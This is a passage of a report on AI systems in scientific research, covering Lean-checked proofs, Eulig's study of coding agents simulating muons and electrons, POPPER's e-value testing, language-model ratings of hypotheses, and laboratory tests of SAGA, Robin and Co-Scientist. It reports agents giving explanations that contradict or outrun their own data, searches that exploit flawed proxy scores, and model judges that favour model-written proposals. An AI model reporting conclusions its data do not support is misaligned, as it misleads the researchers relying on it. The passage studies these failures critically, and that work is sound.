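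A statement in Lean can also differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two-line version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because a proof could then pass Lean's check without proving the intended theorem.

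In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main result. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code.

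A proof can show what follows from a proposed law of nature, such as whether a stress formula behaves correctly when an object rotates, but not whether a real material such as rubber obeys the formula. The search therefore has to rely on weaker checks.

### Twenty-eight attempts to tell two particles apart

A result can look right and still come with a wrong explanation. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this in coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. The agents used Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, to simulate muons and electrons travelling through ice past a light detector. They had to determine whether they could distinguish the two particles by the arrival times of the photons, at distances of 10 to 25 metres.

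A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle. The photons from one short stretch of its path therefore reach the detector almost together, followed by a thin tail of late ones. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that separates them is the early fraction:

f(W) = photons arriving less than W after the first / all photons in the event

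If five photons arrive at 0, 0.3, 0.8, 4 and 15 nanoseconds, then f(1 ns) = 3/5. In one set of simulations at 10 metres, f(1 ns) averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times, an obvious alternative, is almost the same for both particles at 10 metres and is larger for muons only further away.

Eulig wrote four prompts. An open-ended one gave the question and the simulator. Another added five compulsory steps, including a list of what could be wrong with the conclusions. A third supplied the formula for the early fraction. The last asked the agent to compare the early fraction with the standard deviation, and falsely stated that electrons should have the higher early fraction. Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts with each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made one each:

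| Prompt | Valid timing measure (Claude) | Right-looking result, wrong explanation (Claude) | Right-looking result, wrong explanation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five steps | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Formula supplied | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| False statement included | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

The last two columns count the seven attempts whose results held up on their own data but whose explanations contradicted those data or went beyond what they supported. An agent that offered no explanation could not fail in this way, which partly explains why Claude had no such failures with the five steps. Four of the five Claude agents in that group abandoned timing and used the number of photons or a general statistical classifier.

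All three open-ended failures involved the same mistake. Each agent calculated the share of photons in the first 20 to 25 per cent of the event's own duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated them well, and the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst.

The real reason was the number of photons. A typical electron event had about eight times as many as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a very late one that stretched its duration. If the last photon arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 50 nanoseconds and includes nearly the whole burst. With a fixed window of 1 nanosecond, muons have the sharper burst, but none of the three agents tried this. They correctly reported that their measure grew weaker with distance, but they were wrong about why it worked.

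All five Claude agents that received the false statement rejected it because their own simulations contradicted it. One of them then chose the standard deviation as its best measure, explaining that the geometry of a muon's path spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It evidently did not check this explanation as carefully as it had checked the instructions, because its own table gave a standard deviation of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely above the 6.52 for electrons.

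### Testing the explanation under new conditions

Eulig proposes an extra check before anyone accepts such a claim. A reviewer uses the agent's explanation to predict which particle should have the larger value at a distance the agent did not use to justify that explanation, then compares the prediction with a simulation. If the prediction fails, a person examines the claim.

One Gemini agent argued that an electron's shower spreads out its light, so electrons should have a larger standard deviation than muons at every distance. The agent's figures supported this at 10 metres, with 5.68 nanoseconds for electrons and 4.73 for muons. But at 20 metres the value was larger for muons, at 10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10 for electrons. Checking the claim against these figures would have flagged it without any new simulation.

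The check flags four of the seven wrong explanations. Eulig caught the other three, the open-ended failures, by calculating the correct early fraction on the same data, but a researcher looking for an unknown law would have no correct answer to compare with. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the attempts, so their success on all seven is a poor guide to how many new cases they would catch. Passing the check is also weak evidence that an explanation is right, because a guess about which of two values is larger will be right about half the time.

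Noise can also make the check reject a good explanation. At 25 metres only about four photons per event reach the detector, and in 11 of 26 runs of 50 events even the valid early fraction put the particles in the wrong order. A check based on one such run would flag a correct explanation about 40 per cent of the time. Noise affected one of the four flagged cases, in which a Gemini agent claimed that muons have the larger standard deviation. The agent's own run at 25 metres contradicted the claim, but the claim held at that distance when Eulig pooled many runs. Larger runs would make such false flags less common.

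The sample is very small. An agent that found a valid measure in 45 per cent of attempts would still fail five in a row about one time in twenty. Eulig classified every attempt alone, and claims only that these failures occur, not that they are common. The Claude and Gemini agents ran in different software, so the models are hard to compare. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### POPPER: evidence that multiplies

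Several tests of a hypothesis are better than one, but they also create more chances for a false positive. If each of five independent tests has a 10 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 41 per cent. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that limits this overall risk. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute its hypotheses.

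One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A language model derives an implication that existing data can test, for instance that the gene's activity should rise and fall with that of related genes across tissues. The null hypothesis is that there is no such link. In a second step, the model discards implications that have too little to do with the main hypothesis. An agent then writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

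POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

e = κp^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published figures fit κ = ½, for which the formula becomes e = 1/(2√p). The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false positive. For α = 10 per cent the product has to reach 10. Three of the tests for ZAP70 gave:

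| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity follow theirs across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do rare variants of the gene affect related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

The product of the e-values passes 10 at the third test. Huang and colleagues report a final value of 30.78, half the product after three tests, apparently because they assigned an e-value of 0.5 to a fourth test that failed to run.

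The multiplication works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with £1 and stakes everything on each test, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler ever has £10 is at most 1 in 10, however many tests there are, so POPPER can safely stop as soon as the product reaches 10. This makes the method less sensitive, because a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10 by itself.

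To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets, which should remove any real relationship. On the interleukin-2 hypotheses, with a limit of 10 per cent, they found:

| Version | False hypotheses accepted | True hypotheses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.2% | 58.0% |
| The same, without the relevance check | 34.0% | 89.7% |
| The same, with Fisher's older method of combining p-values | 26.4% | 80.0% |
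| POPPER with o1 | 3.1% | 33.6% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78.0% | 83.5% |

The Sonnet version also stayed close to the limit on two other sets of hypotheses, at 8.5 and 10.3 per cent. Nine computational biologists who did the interleukin-2 tasks had error rates similar to POPPER's but took 9.7 times as long. With so few people, a real difference in accuracy could easily go undetected. The result for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that the mathematical guarantee gives no protection if the model designs irrelevant tests or calculates its p-values wrongly.

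### What a large search can break

The guarantee assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, every null hypothesis derived from it is true. This assumption can easily fail in biology. Two genes may be active in the same immune cells although neither regulates the other, so a test for correlation can give a tiny p-value that has no bearing on regulation. Three of the authors rated 90 of the proposed tests and judged that 77 per cent followed strongly from the main hypothesis, compared with 85 per cent according to the automatic check. Shuffling the columns removes such misleading correlations along with the real ones, so the measured error rates probably understate the risk on real data.

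POPPER must also design each test before seeing the data for it, so its designer sees little more than the names of rows and columns. A search like LLM-SR, which fits and ranks its formulas on data, would need to set some of that data aside for these tests. Even that may not be enough for well-known public databases, because the language model may have learned their contents from published papers. The proof assumes that the model's training was independent of the data.

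The limit on false positives applies to one hypothesis at a time, but a search can produce thousands. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the system accepts 60 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. It will accept 6 true hypotheses and 99 false ones. Raising the threshold from 10 to 10,000 would keep the chance of accepting any false hypothesis below 10 per cent, but few true hypotheses would reach it. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the share of false discoveries to future work.

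### How scientists and models rate hypotheses

Asking a language model whether a hypothesis is promising takes much less work than testing it. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such opinions match those of experts. For each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, language models received the scientific puzzle and its background, but not the authors' hypotheses, and proposed their own. The study used 26 models. Bao and colleagues then asked each preprint's authors to rate a selection of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Removing careless answers left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

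Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web, then rated hypotheses on the same scale. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was never higher than 0.35 on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas down sharply. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

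The models also rated hypotheses written by language models as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the language models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36 respectively. In a search that rewards novelty, such a judge could favour proposals merely because they read like a language model's work.

Training on the scientists' preferences helped. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated higher. On biology hypotheses, the model was right 69 per cent of the time for novelty, 62 per cent for feasibility and 67 per cent for probability. They point out that independent reviewers of conference papers agree only 61 per cent of the time, but those reviewers were judging whole papers from other fields, so the figures are not directly comparable.

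The models also rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. The authors had put forward such a null hypothesis in 0.8 per cent of their papers, and all 26 models did so less often. In 90.6 per cent of the cases where the authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the scientific literature, where negative results are scarce. Searches for equations, unlike searches over hypotheses in plain language, have a partial remedy, because the inner fit can set the coefficient of an unnecessary term to zero, as it did in the Scientific Generative Agent's law for water.

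These ratings don't show which hypotheses are true. The scientists knew that language models had written the proposals, and they preferred ideas that resembled their own. More senior scientists were less willing to pursue the proposals, whatever ratings they gave. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly would reproduce these preferences.

### When a convincing result is weak evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain why a high rating or an impressive output can mean so little. Let T stand for "the result is genuine" and C for "the result looks convincing". The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio:

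Λ = p(C | T) / p(C | not T)

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a genuine result looks convincing divided by the chance that a spurious one does. If both chances are close to 1, looking convincing is almost no evidence that a result is genuine.

Their main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from a brain scan. An image generator fills in the details, so the picture can look realistic even if the scan contributed very little. Suppose 95 per cent of genuine reconstructions and 90 per cent of spurious ones look realistic. The ratio of these rates is 1.06, so an observer who gave a reconstruction a 10 per cent chance of being genuine should raise that to only 10.5 per cent after seeing that it looks realistic.

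A harder test is to use the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100. If genuine reconstructions succeed 90 per cent of the time and spurious ones 1 per cent, the ratio is 90, and a success should raise the same observer's confidence that the reconstruction is genuine from 10 to 91 per cent. Kamitani and Shirakawa chose these rates as illustrations and took the example from their own earlier research.

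They think people overrate such results by comparing them with everything that could have appeared. If an observer imagines a million possible images, a good one seems to have had a one-in-a-million chance of arising by luck. But if the generator produces a convincing image 2 per cent of the time without any information from the scan, the observer has overstated the ratio by a factor of 20,000. They call the logarithm of this factor phantom evidence.

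Selection makes matters worse. If a spurious result has a probability γ of passing a test, and a search makes m independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − γ)^m

With γ = 1 per cent and 80 attempts, the number of proposals in a Scientific Generative Agent run, this comes to 55 per cent. The ratio for "something passed" is then below 2, although the ratio for a single attempt could be 90.

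The figures from POPPER allow a rough test of the argument, since the shuffled data show how often the system accepts a false hypothesis. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the system accepted the most true hypotheses of the three models in the table, but it accepted them only 1.07 times as often as false ones (83.5/78.0), so its acceptance was almost no evidence that a hypothesis was true. The ratio was about 7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 11 with o1, which accepted the fewest true hypotheses. The set of hypotheses was small, but the results support the claim that the rate of false acceptance matters most.

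The argument also largely explains the order of the checks. A false theorem will almost never pass Lean, as the rejection of Ikesan's altered statement illustrates, and a wrong law seldom predicts fresh data by luck. But a language model that rates nearly every hypothesis as fairly good will approve many false ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that their warning is weaker where independent checks such as Lean or fresh data are available.

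Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that letting a generative system grade the results adds no evidence, provided the grader has no information beyond the output itself. But a language model can sometimes detect, from its training, that a claim conflicts with known facts. The weak but positive correlations that Bao and colleagues found are consistent with a small amount of such useful information. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that such a grader can be a useful first filter, especially if it has reference answers and comes from a different family of models.

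One way to measure false acceptance is to run the whole procedure on data in which the effect is absent. For an equation search, this involves shuffling the measured outputs, repeating every proposal, fit and selection, and recording the best score. Testing a single formula on shuffled data would not account for the search having chosen the best of many formulas.

A shuffled-data control is harder to build for a recording of a moving material. Shuffling the frames would produce a motion that no material could follow, so a search would fail on it for reasons unrelated to the law. Shuffled data also can't show whether a search can distinguish the true law from a close rival, because both laws would fail on it.

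## Imperfect scores and what laboratory tests have shown

### Picking the top of many noisy predictions

A search for a drug usually maximises predicted activity, because measuring real activity takes too long. The harder it searches for high predictions, the more prediction errors it collects along with them. Suppose the real activities of some molecules follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor's errors follow another curve of the same shape. The predictor is then fairly good, with a correlation of 0.71 between prediction and reality. If a researcher makes only the molecule with the highest prediction, the average outcome is:

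| Molecules scored | Predicted activity of the winner | Real activity of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Activity and error vary equally in this example, so error makes up half of the top-scoring molecule's predicted activity. Scoring more molecules still raises the real activity of the top-scoring one, but the overestimate grows just as fast.

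Prediction errors do more damage when they are larger for some molecules than for others. Suppose a predictor has a standard error of 0.5 on 1,000 molecules that resemble its training data and 2 on another 1,000 that do not. On average, the familiar molecule with the highest predicted activity has a prediction of 3.6 and a real activity of 2.9, while the top unfamiliar molecule has a prediction of 7.2 and a real activity of 1.4. A search that ranks all 2,000 by prediction will almost always choose the unfamiliar molecule, which has about half the real activity of the familiar one. If a language model then revises the top scorers, the next round starts from the region where the predictor is least reliable. The Scientific Generative Agent ran this risk with its learned predictor of molecular properties.

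All of this can happen when the scoring code works correctly, whereas the incomplete transaction schedules described earlier depended on a fault in it. It can also happen without a numerical predictor. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that when a language model reviews the proposals, the reviewer's biases become the objective of the search.

Only some of the improvement in such a search is real, so *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) recommends certifying improvements on held-out measurements. These measurements can show that a score is inflated, but not that it omits something important, such as a molecule's toxicity.

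### SAGA: changing the score between searches

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, address the second problem by having language models add scores and change their weights. In one example, a program designs equipment for separating butanol from water. When it was rewarded only for the purity of the products, its designs separated the two completely but included units that made no difference, because nothing penalised the extra cost.

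Their system, SAGA, is unrelated to the Scientific Generative Agent, despite the similar name. Its inner level runs a complete search for designs, and its outer level changes what that search maximises. In the general formula for a two-level problem, the outer level chooses f, while F is the scientist's real goal. That goal exists only in words, so no program can compute it. The outer level relies instead on a language model's judgement of the results, and it isn't guaranteed to get closer to the goal.

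Each round has four steps:

1. The planner, GPT-5, reads the goal and the report on the previous round, then lists objectives with weights.
2. The implementer finds a scoring function for each objective or has a coding agent write and test one. If an objective is not computable, the planner has to revise it.
3. The optimiser searches for designs that score well.
4. The analyser examines the scores and the designs, reports problems, and decides whether to stop.

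Scientists can review both the plan and the analysis ("co-pilot" mode), comment only on the analysis ("semi-pilot") or let the system run alone ("autopilot").

### One round of the antibiotic search

The antibiotic search began with five scores: predicted antibacterial activity, predicted safety for human cells, novelty, the absence of familiar antibiotic structures, and similarity to a compound available from a supplier. Ten neural networks trained on laboratory screening data predicted the antibacterial activity. The optimiser had a language model combine and alter promising molecules, and it kept 120 for the next generation. It multiplied each molecule's scores together, so a near-zero score on any objective ruled the molecule out. Each search could evaluate up to 10,000 molecules.

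In the first round of one autopilot run, average predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.105. Average drug-likeness, a standard measure of how closely a molecule resembles existing medicines, fell by 0.054 to 0.725, and predicted safety fell by 0.071 to 0.751. The analyser found that more active molecules tended to be less drug-like (correlation −0.37). It also found that 80 per cent of the most active molecules contained primary amines and 40 per cent contained morpholine rings. The body can break down both chemical groups quickly.

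The planner responded with new objectives, including one for metabolic stability. The stability score starts at 1 and drops by 0.15 for each primary amine, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each exposed phenol and 0.10 for each aldehyde or ketone. A molecule with one amine and one morpholine ring therefore scores 0.73. This rule of thumb is another proxy. Swapping the amine for an unlisted group that breaks down just as quickly would raise the score without making the molecule more stable.

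Du and colleagues also ran the optimiser alone, with fixed objectives. It raised predicted activity but lowered drug-likeness, which ended up significantly below that of the full system's molecules. However, the five starting scores did not include drug-likeness, while the instructions to SAGA's planner explicitly asked for it. A chemist could have added the standard formula for drug-likeness by hand. All three modes of SAGA added it early on, and Du and colleagues give this as the reason the modes performed similarly. Objectives added after the first round brought no obvious further improvement.

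REINVENT4, an established program for generating molecules, also produced better candidates with SAGA's final objectives than with the original ones. At least part of the benefit therefore came from the choice of objectives rather than from SAGA's search.

### Twenty-eight molecules and 24 nanobodies

In the main text, Du and colleagues describe the compounds tested in the laboratory as the top 28 that SAGA designed. According to the supplement, however, a program took each design that passed a set of computed checks and looked for close relatives that one of two suppliers could make. It then applied the checks to those relatives, and human experts chose from the ones that passed. The laboratory result therefore tests SAGA, the suppliers' catalogues and the experts together. Du and colleagues do not say how many relatives the experts chose from, so the fraction selected is unknown.

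The laboratory tested the 28 compounds on *E. coli* at 128 micrograms per millilitre. Four cut growth by more than 80 per cent when combined with polymyxin B nonapeptide, a substance that makes the bacterium's outer membrane easier to penetrate. One of the four remained effective down to 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three needed the full 128.

Du and colleagues then tested the same four compounds on cultured human kidney and liver cells. Only one, compound 8, showed minimal toxicity to both at its effective dose. It is also unlike existing antibiotics, with a similarity of 0.28 to the nearest, on a scale where 1 means a match. But it is still a long way from being a medicine. It is one of the three that needed the highest dose, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that its potency and its ability to enter bacteria need to improve.

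Four hits from 28 compounds is a rate of 14 per cent, but with so few compounds the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 33 per cent. The laboratory controls were untreated bacteria and cells, which show that a compound had an effect but not that SAGA chose better than a simpler method would have. To show that, the laboratory would also have to test compounds from the fixed-objective search, or ones that the experts picked without SAGA. If SAGA's true hit rate were 14 per cent and the simpler method's were 5 per cent, the laboratory would need to test about 165 compounds from each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

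The second laboratory test examined whether nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, bound to PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Three of the 24 nanobodies tested did, with dissociation constants of 300, 390 and 395 nanomolar. The dissociation constant is the concentration at which half of the target molecules are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding.

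SAGA's combined score ranked the three binders significantly higher than the other 21 (p = 0.03), and no single measure did. This is a promising sign that the revised objective was a better proxy, but the evidence rests on only three binders, and a different result for one nanobody could remove it. SAGA needed 12,000 structure predictions, compared with 21,120 for Germinal and 60,000 for BoltzGen, two specialised design programs. The comparison with those programs used only computed scores, so it does not show which of the three would have produced the most binders.

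### Nine hypotheses about yeast

*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, a September 2026 news release (Wik, 2026), describes a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The laboratory builds on two earlier robot scientists from Ross King's research. The first, Adam, studied yeast genes. As King recounts, it represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran them with robots and updated the hypotheses' probabilities. The second, Eve, searched for drugs, and the new system uses Eve's equipment.

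In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026), the hypotheses came from a pattern-mining program and a regression, not from the language model. The program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules, and the regression linked those rules to measured levels of amino acids, which gave 1,933 hypotheses. For example, strains with poor resistance to lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine would restore their resistance.

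GPT-4o turned hypotheses into experiments. One agent wrote several plans, a second chose the best, and a third translated it into instructions for the robots. People checked each plan for safety, prepared stock solutions, and moved some plates and files between machines.

The program was meant to select the hypothesis with the highest regression weight for each amino acid. But the first seven hypotheses cover only five of the 16 amino acids, with arginine and glutamate appearing twice, so this rule does not fully explain the selection. In each experiment, yeast grew for 20 hours with and without a stressful chemical and the added nutrient. The control was a different amino acid that the regression had not linked to the stress. An effect counted as specific if the control did not produce a similar one.

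| Added nutrient and stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 2. Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| 3. Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| 4. Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| 5. Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| 6. Arginine, lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
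| 7. Proline, lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| 8. Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| 9. Proline, formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

(The published table has the two signs for hypothesis 3 the other way round, but the text and the growth measurements agree with the version here.)

Three of the nine predictions held up and were specific. Six experiments showed a clear change in resistance, and three of those changes went in the predicted direction, the number expected from random guessing. Nine cases are too few to show that the predictions were no better than chance, but the results provide no evidence that they were better.

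The successful predictions were only partly confirmed. Each hypothesis assumed that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells and that this would change their resistance, but only the first hypothesis passed tests of both assumptions. Glutamate did not clearly build up in the spermine experiment, and the level of aminoadipate in the cells fell, so those two predictions may have been right for the wrong reason. In the first experiment, the control, alanine, also reduced the growth of caffeine-treated yeast, by 32 per cent at 5 millimolar. Arginine reduced it by 19 per cent per millimolar, or about 65 per cent at the same dose.

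The experiments were more useful for finding interactions than for confirming predictions. Lysine strongly protected yeast against concentrated sugar, the opposite of what the hypothesis implied, and Brunnsåker and colleagues found little earlier work directly connecting the two. Hypothesis 8 was developed after the first formic acid experiment showed the opposite effect to the one predicted. A regression on the chemicals measured in those cells ranked substances by their link to resistance, and the system tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one in stock. It improved growth under formic acid by 7 per cent per millimolar. However, aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own, so part of the apparent rescue may arise because cells already badly poisoned by one have little growth left for the other to reduce.

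Hypothesis 9 needed no new experiment because proline had been the control for hypothesis 8. A database search found the relevant measurements, which did not support the prediction.

### Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of language-model agents that propose and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked it for three existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and picked two more himself because they were prominent in the research literature. According to Google DeepMind (2026), his laboratory tested all five on live human liver cells, and the two he chose had no benefit. Google's researchers report anti-fibrotic activity among Co-Scientist's three suggestions.

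Unlike the SAGA experiments, this test directly compares Co-Scientist's choices with a scientist's in the same assay, but it is very small. Even if all three of Co-Scientist's drugs had worked, a random choice of three from the five would have picked those same three one time in ten. The test also includes only one scientist and one way of choosing.

Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, looks for new uses for existing drugs. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a single workflow that proposes hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses the results, while people carry out the experiments. To treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss, Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* lists two hits, KL001 and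 ripasudil, which is already in clinical use. Laboratory tests on cells confirmed ripasudil's effect. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, which pointed to the gene ABCA1 as a possible part of the mechanism.

That list of results doesn't include the number of drugs tested. Two hits would be remarkable if Robin had tested three drugs, but might be no better than ordinary screening if it had tested 200. Judging the hit rate would also require a comparison, such as drugs that a specialist had chosen for the same assay. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's developers say the treatment needs further validation.

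Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". It adds that researchers regularly steer Co-Scientist, so its successes are partly theirs. Clinical Laboratory International cites a commentary by Olivier Elemento, who argues that the validated hypotheses mostly recombine facts already in the literature. Such hypotheses can still help patients, and existing drugs have a known safety record. But success with them is weak evidence that a system could find an unfamiliar mechanism.

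Kosmos is harder to compare with these cases. Du and colleagues classify it as a system that answers research questions in many fields without human intervention. Experts can check what share of such a system's statements are accurate, but that share is not a hit rate. If eight of ten statements correctly repeat known facts and the two new ones are false, the findings are 80 per cent accurate but contain no discovery. Experts would have to count the new claims separately and still test them by experiment.

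### Why laboratory loops run few rounds

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate is almost free and often instant, so a search can use feedback from thousands of failures. In biology, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy.

Laboratory tests are too slow for most of the searches described in this report. If each of LLM-SR's roughly 2,500 rounds required growing yeast for a day, a full run would take nearly seven years. Robots can test many hypotheses at once, but the results then arrive together, so no result can influence which other hypotheses are tested in the same batch.

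A test is only partly informative when it can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. In the yeast experiments, for instance, an added nutrient did not always build up in the cells. Suppose a hypothesis has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and its test succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent if it is false. A success raises the probability to 86 per cent, but a failure lowers it only to 31 per cent. A scientist who abandoned every hypothesis after one failure would discard many true ones, but repeating each test takes time that could go to new hypotheses.

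Sparse results also make it hard to repair a proxy. Du and colleagues evaluated their molecules with 11 computed measures. Twenty-eight laboratory results, only four of them successes, are far too few to work out how much weight to give each measure. In any case, SAGA's outer level learns only from computed scores, and Du and colleagues say that using laboratory feedback would require an extension.

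The usual compromise is to run many rounds on a computer between laboratory tests. This saves time, but each additional round against the same proxy makes it more likely that the winning candidate scores well because of the proxy's errors. How many computed rounds to allow depends on how well the proxy predicts experimental results, which only experiments can measure.

*Autonomous Research Agents* counts nine systems that close the loop from hypothesis to result and back. In seven of them, a program or other mechanical check supplies the result. Outside physical experiments validated the loop in only one, a materials system called CAMEO, which dates from 2020, before the current language models.

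Feedback can come faster in psychology, where many experiments can run online with human volunteers and need no laboratory. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) presents AutoCog, which designs behavioural experiments, collects data, compares theories and revises them. The faster results may be no less noisy, though, because people vary a great deal.

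Several rounds of laboratory testing are also possible in molecular biology if the molecules are easy to make and measure. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), language-model agents chose aptamer sequences over several laboratory rounds. Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target. When the researchers tested the sequences against other targets, many bound indiscriminately. The laboratory had measured binding to the intended target, which was still only a proxy for binding to that target alone. The agents traced the fault to recurring patterns in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures, which restored the selectivity.
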